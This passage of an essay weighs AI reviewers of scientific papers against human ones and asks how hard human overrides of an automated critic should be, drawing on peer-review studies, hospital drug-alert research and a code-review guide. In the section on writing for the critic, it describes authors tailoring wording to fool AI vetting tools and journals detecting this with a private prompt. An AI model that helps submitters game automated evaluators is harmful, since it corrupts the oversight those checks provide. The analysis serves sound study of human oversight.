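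*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) collects other scholars' objections. Almost all the papers were quantitative, a language model wrote the headings under which GPT-5.5 compared the reviews, and the editors may not have known the papers' fields. Erz still thinks language models are excellent at reviewing, and uses them on his own drafts. The objection about the editors is the most relevant to overrides, because an editor from outside a paper's subfield may credit the AI for a criticism that a specialist would dismiss.

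King and Worthington did not measure whether papers improved more after an AI review than after a human one, or what would happen to a field if most journals switched to AI. Their study also doesn't settle who should decide what to publish. RapidPeer tells its reviewers not to concentrate on whether a paper meets a particular standard, which is all that an automated check for minimum quality has to determine.

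### What specialists thought of each criticism

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists spent 469 hours on the ratings, and each judged papers in a subfield they knew. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI models that could open the papers' data and code. For each paper, the scientists also picked the best and the weakest human reviewer.

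| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Weakest human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI models were wrong more often than the best human, but their correct points tended to be more important. Only GPT-5.2 was clearly ahead of the best human on the combined measure in the last column.

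These rates favor the AI reviews, which could contain at most five criticisms each. The best human reviewers made 544 criticisms that passed all three tests, about twice as many as GPT-5.2's 259. Authors who want as much good advice as possible might still prefer the human review, while an area chair with only ten minutes might prefer GPT-5.2's short list.

Differences between the studies may explain why AI made more incorrect criticisms than the best human in Kim and colleagues' study but far fewer incorrect claims than paid experts at Harvard. King and Worthington used a newer model, and Kim and colleagues compared AI with the best of up to three reviewers, chosen with hindsight. The two studies also counted different things. In one example from Kim and colleagues, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. This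 was true, so a check against the manuscript would find no error, but a physicist called the criticism irrelevant because CERN, the European physics laboratory, keeps such material in-house and nobody expects authors to release it.

The scientists criticized AI most often for lacking knowledge of a field's norms, which they mentioned in 54 of 260 comments about its faults. The area chair who rescued the graph paper had this knowledge, so the study supports letting specialists overrule a critic on such points. It gives less support to overrides by chairs from a neighbouring field, who may not know the norms either.

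In another 37 comments, the AI said something was missing that was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 faulted a study of air pollution for not correcting a known bias, although the paper described the correction and gave the equation. Anyone can catch this kind of mistake by searching the paper, so a conference could have an assistant check every "missing" item before a chair looks at it.

The scientists also praised the AI for work that people rarely do. GPT-5.2 compared one paper's equations with the submitted code and found that readers couldn't tell which version of the method its authors had run. The specialist who rated this criticism was impressed, and admitted to not regularly checking code because it takes too long. A chair who overrules such a criticism without opening the code is probably making a mistake.

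### Why the journal comparisons disagree

Two comparisons from 2026 seem to contradict each other. Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok studied reviews of 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open*. According to King and Worthington's summary, the human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. The study concludes that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight and critical judgement.

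Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *AI as a peer reviewer*, found results more favourable to AI using 40 manuscripts sent to a cardiology journal. They used Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini in a mode that lets the model research a question at length, then reworded every review to hide its origin. Two editors gave the AI reviews an average of 13.2 points out of 14 and the human reviews 11.4. AI scored higher on five of the seven criteria the researchers highlight, including precision and balance.

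Part of the explanation may be what each study rewarded. Fluent models can easily write balanced and conclusive reviews, and one AI review can score full marks for both qualities. Variety is harder for a single reviewer to achieve. Kim and colleagues found that only about a quarter of one human reviewer's criticisms also appeared in another's review of the same paper, so comparing two or three human reports with one AI report will favour people on variety.

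The model and the prompt also make a large difference. Moshirfar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers*, found that people scored far higher than AI when reviewing 300 manuscripts submitted to three ophthalmology journals. But the study used two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, with a two-sentence prompt. Reviews also earned marks for citing line numbers and other papers, which neither model did or was told to do. AAAI's results suggest that a staged system would have done better even with the same models.

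These studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Older models given a short prompt do worse than specialists, but newer models given more time and better instructions often write better reviews than specialists do.

### From a useful review to a decision

A reviewer can give excellent advice on improving a paper and still be poor at deciding whether to accept it. The eye-medicine study is an extreme example. Human reviewers recommended rejecting 73% of the manuscripts, while each AI model recommended rejecting 2%, so using either model to screen submissions would have let almost everything through.

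A conference could correct mere leniency by making the critic stricter, but only if the critic is at least somewhat harsher about bad papers than about good ones. Moshirfar and colleagues scored how favourable each set of comments was, from −2 to 2, and these models failed that test:

| Source of comments | Papers the editor accepted | Papers the editor rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.24 | −1.05 |
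| GPT-4o | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

GPT-4o's comments were, if anything, slightly more positive about the papers that the editor rejected, so no cutoff based on such comments could usefully screen out papers.

The newer models in the cardiology study did much better. Treating any recommendation short of rejection as a vote to publish, Zancanaro and colleagues compared the votes with what the journal had decided:

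| | AI agreed with the journal | Majority of human reviewers agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers | 15 of 20 | 14 of 16 |
| Rejected papers | 12 of 20 | 9 of 16 |
| All papers | 67.5% | 71.9% |

The human figures leave out eight papers on which the reviewers split evenly. If we count each of those as half right, people also score 67.5%. The comparison slightly favours people, because the editor read their reviews before deciding and never saw the AI's. But AI would have rejected a quarter of the papers that the journal accepted, while the human majority would have rejected an eighth. With so few papers, the difference may be due to chance, but it matters because wrongful rejection is the error that a floor makes hardest to undo.

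Agreement with an editor is also a weak test of whether a critic is right. Kim and colleagues recall two experiments at NeurIPS, in 2014 and 2021, in which two committees reviewed the same submissions, about a tenth of the total. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If the committees had accepted a quarter of papers at random, each would have rejected about three-quarters of the other's choices, so human decisions reflect real information but also a great deal of luck. A critic that disagrees with an editor on a third of papers could be worse than the editor, equally good, or better.

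The same doubt applies to the tests of grant scoring. To learn whether people or AI decide better, a conference would need to measure each paper's worth later, such as by checking whether other teams could reproduce its results, and do the same for rejected papers.

Turner concludes that AI can take over much of the work of improving papers, while an accountable editor should decide whether a sound paper is important enough to publish. That may be a good division of labour, but it relies on the accountability argument. None of these studies shows that editors recognise importance better than current AI does.

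### Choosing which experiments to run

In October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn's "TasteVal" tested a version of research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. People who concede that AI is good at finding errors often say that it lacks this ability. Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 recruited experts worked on eight open-ended problems in AI research. They designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results, while a coding agent did the programming, so coding skill mattered little. Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each problem.

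People therefore no longer have a clear advantage in deciding which experiment to run next, at least where experiments are quick and progress is easy to measure. But Opus 5.5 could try an idea, see the result and change course, whereas an area chair has to judge somebody else's idea from a finished paper, often years before anyone knows what it leads to.

AI has done worse than human researchers are estimated to do at choosing between research proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The right answers were the preferences of experienced researchers, who discussed their disagreements and kept only the choices they felt strongly about. The team estimated that human researchers would agree with those answers 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and guessing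 would give 50%.

This doesn't prove that researchers choose better projects, because a model with better judgment than theirs would lose marks for every pair on which it disagreed with them. "TasteVal" avoids that problem by using the results of the experiments to determine who chose well. Together, the two results suggest that people still know best what other experts in their field will like. That is a reason to let chairs overrule the critic if a conference wants its program to reflect the field's current opinion. There is no comparable evidence that either people or AI are better at finding the papers that will matter most in ten years.

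### Papers unlike anything before them

Other reasons for keeping human authority don't require people to be better on average. The Spanish foundation, for example, worries that a critic trained on past decisions may reject work because it is new. According to the newsletter Scalene (2025), the biologist Giorgio Gilestro made a related argument in *Nature* in December 2025, that AI can handle part of what peer review is for but cannot recognise work that will change a field.

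The AAAI pilot offers some support. In written comments on the AI reviews, the most common complaint was that they judged novelty, significance and likely impact poorly. The system also missed more planted flaws in papers' claims to significance than in any other category. But missing such a flaw means wrongly passing a paper, and the worry about unusual work is mainly that AI will wrongly reject it. The pilot couldn't reveal that kind of error because the AI rejected nothing.

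Human reviewers can't be relied on to judge unorthodox research fairly either. King and Worthington list resistance to unorthodox findings among the well-known faults of human review, and the foundation's readers rejected both of the unusual projects that later won funding. A chair who knows her subfield's norms well may be impatient with someone who breaks them on purpose.

Retraining the critic on what happened to papers after review, instead of on reviewers' verdicts, might do more, because the critic wouldn't have to inherit the reviewers' dislikes. A later issue of Scalene describes ReviewGuard, a language model whose developers report that it can predict which rejected papers will attract many citations, including some that human reviewers undervalued.

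This approach works better for papers than for grant proposals because a rejected paper is usually published elsewhere. All 20 papers that the cardiology journal rejected were eventually published. Selective labels are therefore less of a problem, although a paper may have improved a lot between rejection and publication. Citations are also a poor measure of quality, because papers on fashionable topics get more of them and they can take a decade to accumulate. A critic trained on citations might therefore replace one bias against unusual work with another.

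### Several critics, one mistake

At the Spanish foundation, a proposal fails only if several critics agree that it should. The same rule would protect good papers only to the extent that the critics make different mistakes.

Kim and colleagues compared every criticism in a review with every criticism in the other reviews of the same paper. When both reviews came from AI, 21% of pairs of criticisms made the same point about the same part of the paper, compared with only about 3% when both came from people. Length explains some of this gap. Human reviews contained about twice as many criticisms, so even if two people shared the same proportion of their points as two AI models, matching pairs would make up only about half as large a share. Allowing for this still leaves a roughly threefold difference.

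The overlap shows that a panel of AI reviewers is less varied than its size suggests, but it doesn't measure shared errors directly because it includes correct criticisms as well as wrong ones. Together, the three models raised only 59% of the human criticisms that specialists judged correct, significant and well supported.

An invented example shows why shared mistakes matter when critics enforce a minimum standard. Suppose each of three critics wrongly fails 20% of good papers, and a conference stops only the papers that all three fail. If their mistakes are independent, the conference stops 8 of every 1,000 good papers. If the critics always give the same verdict on half of all papers, and their mistakes are independent on the rest, it stops 104, which is 13 times as many.

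It could add a fourth critic of the same kind, or a person who is no more accurate but makes her mistakes independently. Either of them may rescue what the first three failed. With 1,000 good papers and 1,000 poor ones, the results are:

| Who checks the failed papers | Good papers rescued | Poor papers rescued |
|---|---|---|
| A fourth critic of the same kind | 3 | 51 |
| An equally accurate person | 83 | 131 |

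The person lets through about 1.6 poor papers for every good one she saves, while the fourth critic lets through 16. She is worth having even though she is no more accurate than the software. A slightly less accurate reviewer would also be worth having if her errors differed enough from the software's.

In practice, human and AI reviewers are not fully independent. In the cardiology study, AI and human reviewers agreed in 87% of comparisons, while two human reviewers of the same paper agreed in 80%. Each side matched the journal's decision about 68% of the time. If their disagreements with the journal had been unrelated, they would have agreed with each other in fewer than 60% of comparisons. Either people and AI misjudged many of the same papers, or the editor did. A conference should therefore measure how often its chairs and its AI critic misjudge the same papers before relying on the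 chairs to catch the critic's errors.

Widely spread scores don't show that AI reviewers' errors are independent, since two reviewers can have very different standards and still rank papers in the same order and overlook the same flaw. *Research Analysis*, a study of the three AI reviewers at Agents4Science, found that the gap between the highest and lowest score for a paper averaged 2.4 points on a six-point scale. Much of this gap came from differences in strictness, as one reviewer gave an average score of 2.3 and another 4.2.

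### Writing for the critic

Authors who know which critic will review their paper can tailor it to that critic. Some respondents to the AAAI survey feared that authors would do this instead of improving the science. The worry is reasonable, since AI tools meant to vet research are easy to fool (Ananya, 2026, *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*, *Science News*).

Writing for the critic can improve a paper, as when authors add a control experiment that the critic flagged as missing. It becomes a problem when authors can meet the critic's criteria by changing only the wording, which is easier for clarity or importance than for the correctness of a proof.

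When researchers learn how to get past the critic, false passes increase and rejections also become less reliable. In the first invented example, the critic fails 560 poor papers and 60 good ones, so a failed paper has about a 10% chance of being good. Suppose researchers learn how to get half of those poor papers past the critic but don't bother doing so for the good ones. False passes triple, from 140 to 420. The critic now fails 280 poor papers and the same 60 good ones, so the chance that a failed paper is good rises to about 18%. Chairs should then be more willing to rescue failed papers, and the papers that passed need closer reading.

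Human reviewers can be flattered too, but an author seldom knows who they will be and can't try out twenty drafts on them first. If anyone can run the AI critic, authors can test as many drafts on it as they like. King and Worthington nevertheless suggest, among other options, that journals publish an official prompt and ask authors to submit the resulting AI review with their paper, along with a letter explaining where they disagree with it. As Turner describes the scheme, the editor would also see a second AI review, from a prompt that the journal keeps private, and would call in human reviewers for hard cases.

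The letter would let authors supply private information before anyone rejects their papers. The second review would let the journal look for papers that do well on the public prompt and badly on the private one, which suggests that their authors have been writing for the public prompt. But if both prompts run on the same model, a paper that wrongly passes one may well pass the other. The journal would do better to use a different model for the second review and have people read a random sample of the papers that pass both.

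## How hard should it be to override the critic?

An institution that lets reviewers overrule its critic must also decide how much effort an override should take. If it takes one click, people may dismiss correct verdicts along with wrong ones, but if it takes three signatures, they may give up on overrides that were right. Hospitals have the longest record of trying to strike this balance, because their software has been checking prescriptions for more than twenty years. Their critics are mostly fixed rules, such as a list of drugs that patients should not take together, so their experience is a poor guide to the quality of a language model's verdicts but a better guide to how people respond to the steps an override requires.

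### From a notice to a block

Three hospital systems cover most of the range of how hard an override can be. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) describes software that sorted drug interactions into three levels of danger at 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues, 2022) examines a more demanding warning at University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium. *Preventing Overrides of Severe Drug Allergy Alerts Initiative* (Abu Esba, Al Moaiseib and colleagues, 2024) describes a rule at a group of Saudi government hospitals that brings in a second prescriber.

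| What the prescriber must do to go ahead | Where | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, as the notice doesn't interrupt | Harvard practices | A possible, less serious interaction |
| Pick a reason from a list | Harvard practices | An interaction likely to cause serious injury |
| Type a reason and enter a password | Leuven | A very severe interaction |
| Get a second prescriber to sign | Saudi hospitals | A drug that has given this patient a severe allergic reaction |
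| Stop the other drug | Harvard practices | A life-threatening interaction |

There is little good evidence on the mildest option, a notice that doesn't interrupt. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* found that every study of such notices reported good results, but none was a randomised trial.

The last row, a block with no exceptions, makes sense only where the rule is almost never wrong or a wrong block does little harm. A conference could safely use one to reject submissions with no text, but not to enforce an automated judgement about a proof.

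The Saudi rule followed an accident in which a prescriber, a pharmacist and a nurse all bypassed the same allergy alert, and the patient was harmed. A task force limited the rule to cases where the drug ordered exactly matches one on the patient's allergy record and the recorded reaction was severe. It left out related drugs because the evidence that they cause the same reaction is often weak and patients would lose useful treatments.

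If the second prescriber approves the order, the software adds an emergency kit for treating an allergic reaction. The kit limits the harm from a wrong override but does not prevent one. A conference could do something similar by sending a paper to a reviewer who knows the subfield whenever the critic's objection is overruled as a "standard omission". Abu Esba and colleagues planned two years of monitoring but had no results when they published. The accident is a reason for caution, since three people had already let the order through.

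### The Philadelphia trial

In August 2006, researchers led by Brian Strom at the University of Pennsylvania began a randomised trial of an alert that was nearly a hard stop. It warned against prescribing the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, because patients who take both are much more likely to bleed.

The researchers assigned 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals to either the new gate or the usual practice, in which a pharmacist intervened. The new gate blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs, according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system. The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) with the new gate and 20 of 148 (13.5%) with the usual practice.

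The university's ethics board ended the trial after about six months because the gate had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately. Two had waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, though none came to harm. The board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the gate was so obviously better than the usual practice that withholding it from any patients would be unethical.

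Under the usual practice, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have ended in success, so the gate changed about 85 orders and delayed four treatments. If such a delay is as harmful as a bleed, the gate did more good than harm provided that the two drugs would have caused bleeding in more than four of those 85 cases, or about one in 21. The success rates don't show whether this happened, because they measure changes in orders rather than bleeds. They also include cases where a clinician gave up on an urgently needed drug.

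The delays are a good reason to base the requirements for an override on how soon the decision is due. An area chair with a week to decide can wait a day for a colleague's consent, but a doctor treating a severe infection can't.

### Do harder stops help patients?

In 2018, Powers and colleagues at Yale reviewed 32 articles on hard stops. According to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, only four of the studies compared hard stops with soft ones. Hard stops did better in three of them. In the fourth, on renewing orders to restrain patients, both kinds did better than no alert, with no difference between them. None of the 32 articles compared how often patients came to harm under each kind.

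Some users also found ways around the blocks. In one study, a note template required doctors to record the purpose of chemotherapy before they could finish the note. They avoided the template, and the hospital's records did not improve. In another, the researchers suspected that users were entering false data to stay below the level that triggered the block. False data is worse than an override because it hides the disagreement and spoils the records needed to check the critic. Where users accepted the blocks, researchers credited testing with users, quick responses to complaints and, in one study, the rarity of the alerts.

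It isn't clear that drug-interaction alerts of any strength protect patients. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) pooled eight studies with 43,413 patients. The alerts modestly changed what clinicians prescribed. With alerts, the odds of the harmful interactions they targeted were 14% lower, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from 44% lower to 34% higher. Hospitals therefore know much more about how to change what clinicians prescribe than about when it is worth changing.

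### Warnings that people click through

*Alert fatigue* is the tendency to stop paying attention to warnings after seeing many irrelevant ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how dismissing false alarms can become a habit, so that clinicians also dismiss alerts that could prevent harm.

The Harvard-affiliated practices had already removed many unimportant warnings. From 2009 to 2011, their software still issued 24,849 alerts that clinicians could override by picking a reason, and they accepted only 40%. Slight and colleagues reviewed eight random overrides from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, among those with at least 20 alerts. They judged 338 of the 496 (68.2%) appropriate. Many of the others put patients at risk of serious problems, such as a sharp fall in blood pressure.

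The 68.2% share of appropriate overrides is not an estimate for clinicians in general, because the sample came from the heaviest overriders. People who override nearly every alert probably think less about each one, in which case the usual share would be higher. But their patients may also take drugs that set off more false alarms, which would make the usual share lower.

Requiring clinicians to give a reason didn't ensure that they acted on it. In 121 of the appropriate overrides, the clinician promised to monitor the patient as recommended, but the charts showed that this happened in only 43. Across all the reasons, 214 of the 496 overrides (43%) were both appropriate and followed by the right action or supported by the chart. Clinicians also picked "other" 98 times and left the explanation blank in 80 of those cases. The charts contained a possible reason for 70 of the 80, so clinicians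 who left the explanation blank probably had a reason in most cases.

Software could act on a clinician's reason as well as store it. When she picks "will monitor", the software could order the blood test. When she writes that the patient has already tolerated both drugs, it could check the patient's record for them.

Reviewers sometimes override a critic because they want more information, not because they disagree with it. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of blood-pressure alerts for kidney patients, clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts. In 650 of those cases, they said they would first repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. A conference that offers its chairs only "confirm" and "rescue" would lose this distinction, so chairs also need a way to ask the authors a question before deciding.

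### What a high override rate means

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts. Two newer reviews of drug-interaction alerts give pooled override rates of 90% (*Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems*, 2024) and about 80% (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, 2025).

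Rates this high could mean that the critic is poor, that its users are careless, or both. In one study that Poly and colleagues reviewed, intensive-care clinicians overrode 93% of warnings about doses, and 88.8% of those overrides were appropriate. In another, outpatient clinicians overrode 78.2% of warnings about doses for patients with weak kidneys, but only 29.4% of those overrides were appropriate.

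Even the share of appropriate overrides can mislead. In this invented example, three hospitals each receive 1,000 alerts and override 900:

| Hospital | Correct alerts | Correct alerts accepted | False alerts accepted | Overrides that were appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor critic, careful users | 50 | 45 | 55 | 99% |
| Better critic, careless users | 500 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Poor critic, careless users | 100 | 10 | 90 | 90% |

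Users at the last hospital ignore nine in ten correct alerts. They look careful because nine in ten of their overrides are appropriate, but that rate is high only because the critic is so often wrong. To find this out, the hospital would need specialists to judge a random sample of both accepted and overridden alerts, without knowing which were which.

The missing data can make a large difference, as the results from Leuven show. Doctors there had to type a reason and enter a password to override an alert, yet they overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts. Pharmacists later reviewed 14,320 of the overrides and saw no need to act on 96.8% of them.

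The critic's design caused much of this. The software looked for dangerous pairs among drugs that doctors had ordered within seven days of each other, so it warned about patients who were switching from one blood thinner to another and would never take both. Pairs of blood thinners caused half of all alerts. Most overrides of these alerts were harmless, but in 88 of the 8,159 that pharmacists reviewed, the patient really was on both drugs. Those overrides were serious mistakes, and the doctors accepted the pharmacists' advice every time.

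If the reviewed overrides were typical, Leuven's doctors wrongly overrode about 1,070 alerts. They accepted 4,521. If all the accepted alerts were correct, the doctors acted on about 81% of the correct alerts they received. If accepted alerts were correct no more often than overridden ones, they acted on only about 12%. The hospital can't tell where the true figure lies in this range without reviewing accepted alerts too.

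Correcting the seven-day rule should still come first. Asking for a second signature would have made doctors spend more time on thousands of false alarms. Other systems have similar problems. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in eleven justified any action before the patient's next regular visit.

Sorting alerts by severity is a common remedy. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites an analysis of 2004 data by Paterno and colleagues, in which clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe warnings where the software sorted alerts by severity and 34% where it did not. Sorting may have made clinicians more attentive, but if the software also blocked the most severe combinations, as it did at the Harvard-affiliated practices, they had to accept those warnings.

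### Gates that deter the wrong overrides

The ideal requirement for overriding the critic would deter wrong overrides without discouraging right ones. A password can't do this, because entering it takes the same effort whether or not the reviewer has information the critic lacked. Asking for a fact that someone else can check is more selective, because reviewers who have such a fact can meet the requirement more easily.

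Suppose a conference's chairs want to rescue 100 papers, 40 of them good. A tedious form might put them off half of these rescues, whatever the quality of the paper. A request to cite the standard result that the authors left out might deter 5 good rescues and 40 poor ones. Counting each false pass as 1 unit of harm, the gates have these effects:

| Gate | Good rescues deterred | Poor rescues deterred | Harm avoided if both errors are equally bad | Harm avoided if a false rejection is nine times as bad |
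|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tedious form | 20 | 30 | 10 | −150 |
| Checkable fact | 5 | 40 | 35 | −5 |

Asking chairs for a fact is clearly better than using the form. But where false rejections are nine times as bad as false acceptances, even this requirement does slightly more harm than good, so the conference should let chairs rescue papers with one click. It can still ask for reasons, as long as the rescue doesn't depend on them.

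### Limited adjustments

An institution can also limit the size or number of overrides instead of making each one harder. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested both limits in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016). They asked 288 people to forecast how 20 real students had scored on a standardised maths test, and offered a bonus of up to $5 for accuracy. Everyone could use a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

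One group had to choose between using only the model's forecasts and using only their own. Another could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles. A third could replace any 10 of the model's 20 forecasts, and a fourth saw all of the model's forecasts and could use them as much or as little as they liked.

People were considerably more likely to choose the model if they could change its forecasts, and they did better as a result. In a second experiment, how much they could change the forecasts made little difference to their choice. In a third, people with limited freedom to adjust the forecasts were about as satisfied as those with complete freedom, and after feedback they made more accurate forecasts. So a little control seems enough to overcome much of people's reluctance to use an imperfect algorithm.

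The participants in the first experiment had the same facts about each student as the model, but a chair who knows something the critic doesn't needs a different kind of limit. Suppose the critic scores papers from 0 to 100 and passes those that score at least 50. If the chair may add at most 10 points, she can rescue a paper that scored 45. But if the critic gives a paper 15 because its proof skips a step that everyone in the subfield leaves out, she can't rescue it.

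A quota of rescues would let her do so. But it would restrict the best reviewers as much as the worst, as a cap would have done with the bail judges, and a chair with an unusual batch of papers might run out of rescues. Limiting the size of adjustments suits reviewers who mostly add noise, while a quota suits those who occasionally know a decisive fact.

### AI findings that don't block a change

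Software teams have adopted a review process that gives the automated critic no power by default. When a programmer proposes a change to shared code, another person normally has to approve it. In Anthropic's guide to code review with its model Claude, the model checks every proposed change for bugs, security problems and departures from the team's plans, and ranks each finding as "Important" or a "Nit", a minor point. The findings neither approve nor block the change, which still needs approval from a code owner, the person responsible for that part of the code.

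The guide includes several measures to keep that approval meaningful. GitHub, a service where many teams store their code, can count a bot's approval as one of the approvals a change needs, so the guide tells teams to make sure code owners are people and to cancel an approval if the code changes afterwards. To prevent alert fatigue, its sample policy allows at most five minor findings per review and leaves out anything that automated tests already enforce. The team's technical lead rates the findings once a month to improve the reviewer.

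In one of the guide's examples, the critic has information that a human reviewer could miss. Claude, as the critic, objects that part of an insurer's website requests data every time the page redraws. The project's plan says to store the data, because an older system behind the website allows only 50 requests a second. A person looking only at the changed lines would not see the plan.

A code owner could dismiss that finding without reading it, so a team may want a stronger gate. Teams can use the guide's method to block changes based on the number of serious findings. They should name somebody who can quickly clear a false alarm, or the block may delay an urgent repair, much as the Philadelphia gate delayed urgent drugs. Anthropic, which sells the service, suggests comparing the defects that reviewers catch with those that reach users. To judge a block, a team would also need to count the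 good changes it delayed.

### A third reader for disagreements

A conference could let a third reader decide whenever the chair and the critic disagree. In the first invented example, the critic fails 620 papers, 60 of them good. A chair reads all 620 and wants to rescue 48 good papers and 112 poor ones. A third reader, who is as accurate as the chair and whose mistakes are independent of the chair's, then reads only those 160.

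| Rule for papers the critic fails | Human readings | False rejections | False passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rescue | 0 | 60 | 140 |
| The chair can rescue alone | 620 | 12 | 252 |
| A third reader settles disagreements | 780 | 22 | 162 |

Using the third reader instead of letting the chair alone rescue papers prevents about 90 false passes but causes about 10 more false rejections. This is worthwhile only if a false rejection is less than about nine times as bad as a false pass, and the work of 160 more readings lowers that limit. The third reader should judge each paper before seeing either verdict.

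Leuven's pharmacists do a similar job, but they aren't independent, because they read the doctor's reason for each override. They check overrides every day except Sunday, as part of a wider service that takes half of a full-time post. Doctors accepted about 360 of their recommendations on drug interactions, or one for every 40 overrides the pharmacists reviewed.

Hospitals that check overridden drug warnings afterwards don't make patients wait for urgent drugs, but a patient may take a dangerous combination before a pharmacist sees the order. Checking afterwards would be safer at a conference, where wrongly rescuing a paper from the critic's rejection wastes a few hours of reviewing. The conference could let every rescue go ahead and have a third reader examine a sample.

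### Choosing what to ask a person

Reviewers' time is limited, so it helps to know which of their judgements the critic can't already predict. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, offer a method for finding out. It chooses which aspects of a paper a person should judge, rather than which papers she should read:

1. Divide the review into ten aspects, such as clarity, originality and whether the evidence supports the claims.
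2. Have a language model score every aspect of every paper.
3. Use past reviews to estimate how well the model's scores predict people's judgements of each aspect, and how much the unpredicted part matters to the paper's overall score.
4. Ask a person about the two or three aspects with the highest value, and combine her answers with the model's scores.

In the simplest case, with one human score per aspect, the value of asking about aspect j is

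Rⱼ = βⱼ² Var(Hⱼ − Ĥⱼ).

Here Hⱼ is the human judgement, Ĥⱼ is the best prediction of it from the model's scores, and βⱼ measures how strongly the difference between them predicts the overall score. If the model always rates clarity 0.2 too high, there is no point in asking a person, because subtracting 0.2 corrects the error. If it rates every paper's originality at 0.7 while people's ratings vary widely, asking a person is worthwhile, provided originality affects the overall score.

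Tan and colleagues tested the method on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. They tried to predict each paper's average reviewer score on a scale from 1 to 10. These are the results with GPT-5-mini, a small, cheap model:

| Basis of the prediction | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| The model's own overall score | 1.87 |
| The model's aspect scores, fitted to past reviews | 0.70 |
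| Human judgements of all ten aspects | 0.48 |
| The model's aspect scores and human judgements of three aspects | 0.48 |

When GPT-5-mini decided alone, it recommended accepting 96% of the papers the conference had rejected. Its scores on separate aspects of a paper were still useful once the researchers fitted them to past reviews.

When limited to three questions, the best-performing version of the method chose the same ones for every paper: whether the evidence supports the claims, how original the work is and how much it matters. A conference could therefore use a short fixed questionnaire. Asking about the aspects where person and model seemed likely to disagree most did clearly worse. The best questions for people might be different with a stronger model, so a conference would have to repeat the analysis whenever it changed its critic.

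A language model extracted the human judgements in this test from old reviews, so no reviewer answered three questions. The same reviewers had also given the scores that the researchers were trying to predict. When the researchers instead used one person's review to predict the other reviewers' scores, two aspects still gave 86% to 94% of the improvement from all ten. But this measures only agreement with reviewers. Tan and colleagues also make no claim about time saved, because a reviewer has to read the paper however few questions she answers.

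The method overlooks rare but serious problems. Fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed ethics, so human judgements of that aspect hardly varied and the formula never selected it. Tan and colleagues recommend that a conference decide in advance which aspects a person must always judge, whatever the formula selects. Adding ethics to the list means one more question per paper and barely changes the accuracy of the predictions. They also recommend giving a random share of papers a full human review, which could reveal errors in the aspects that people no longer check.
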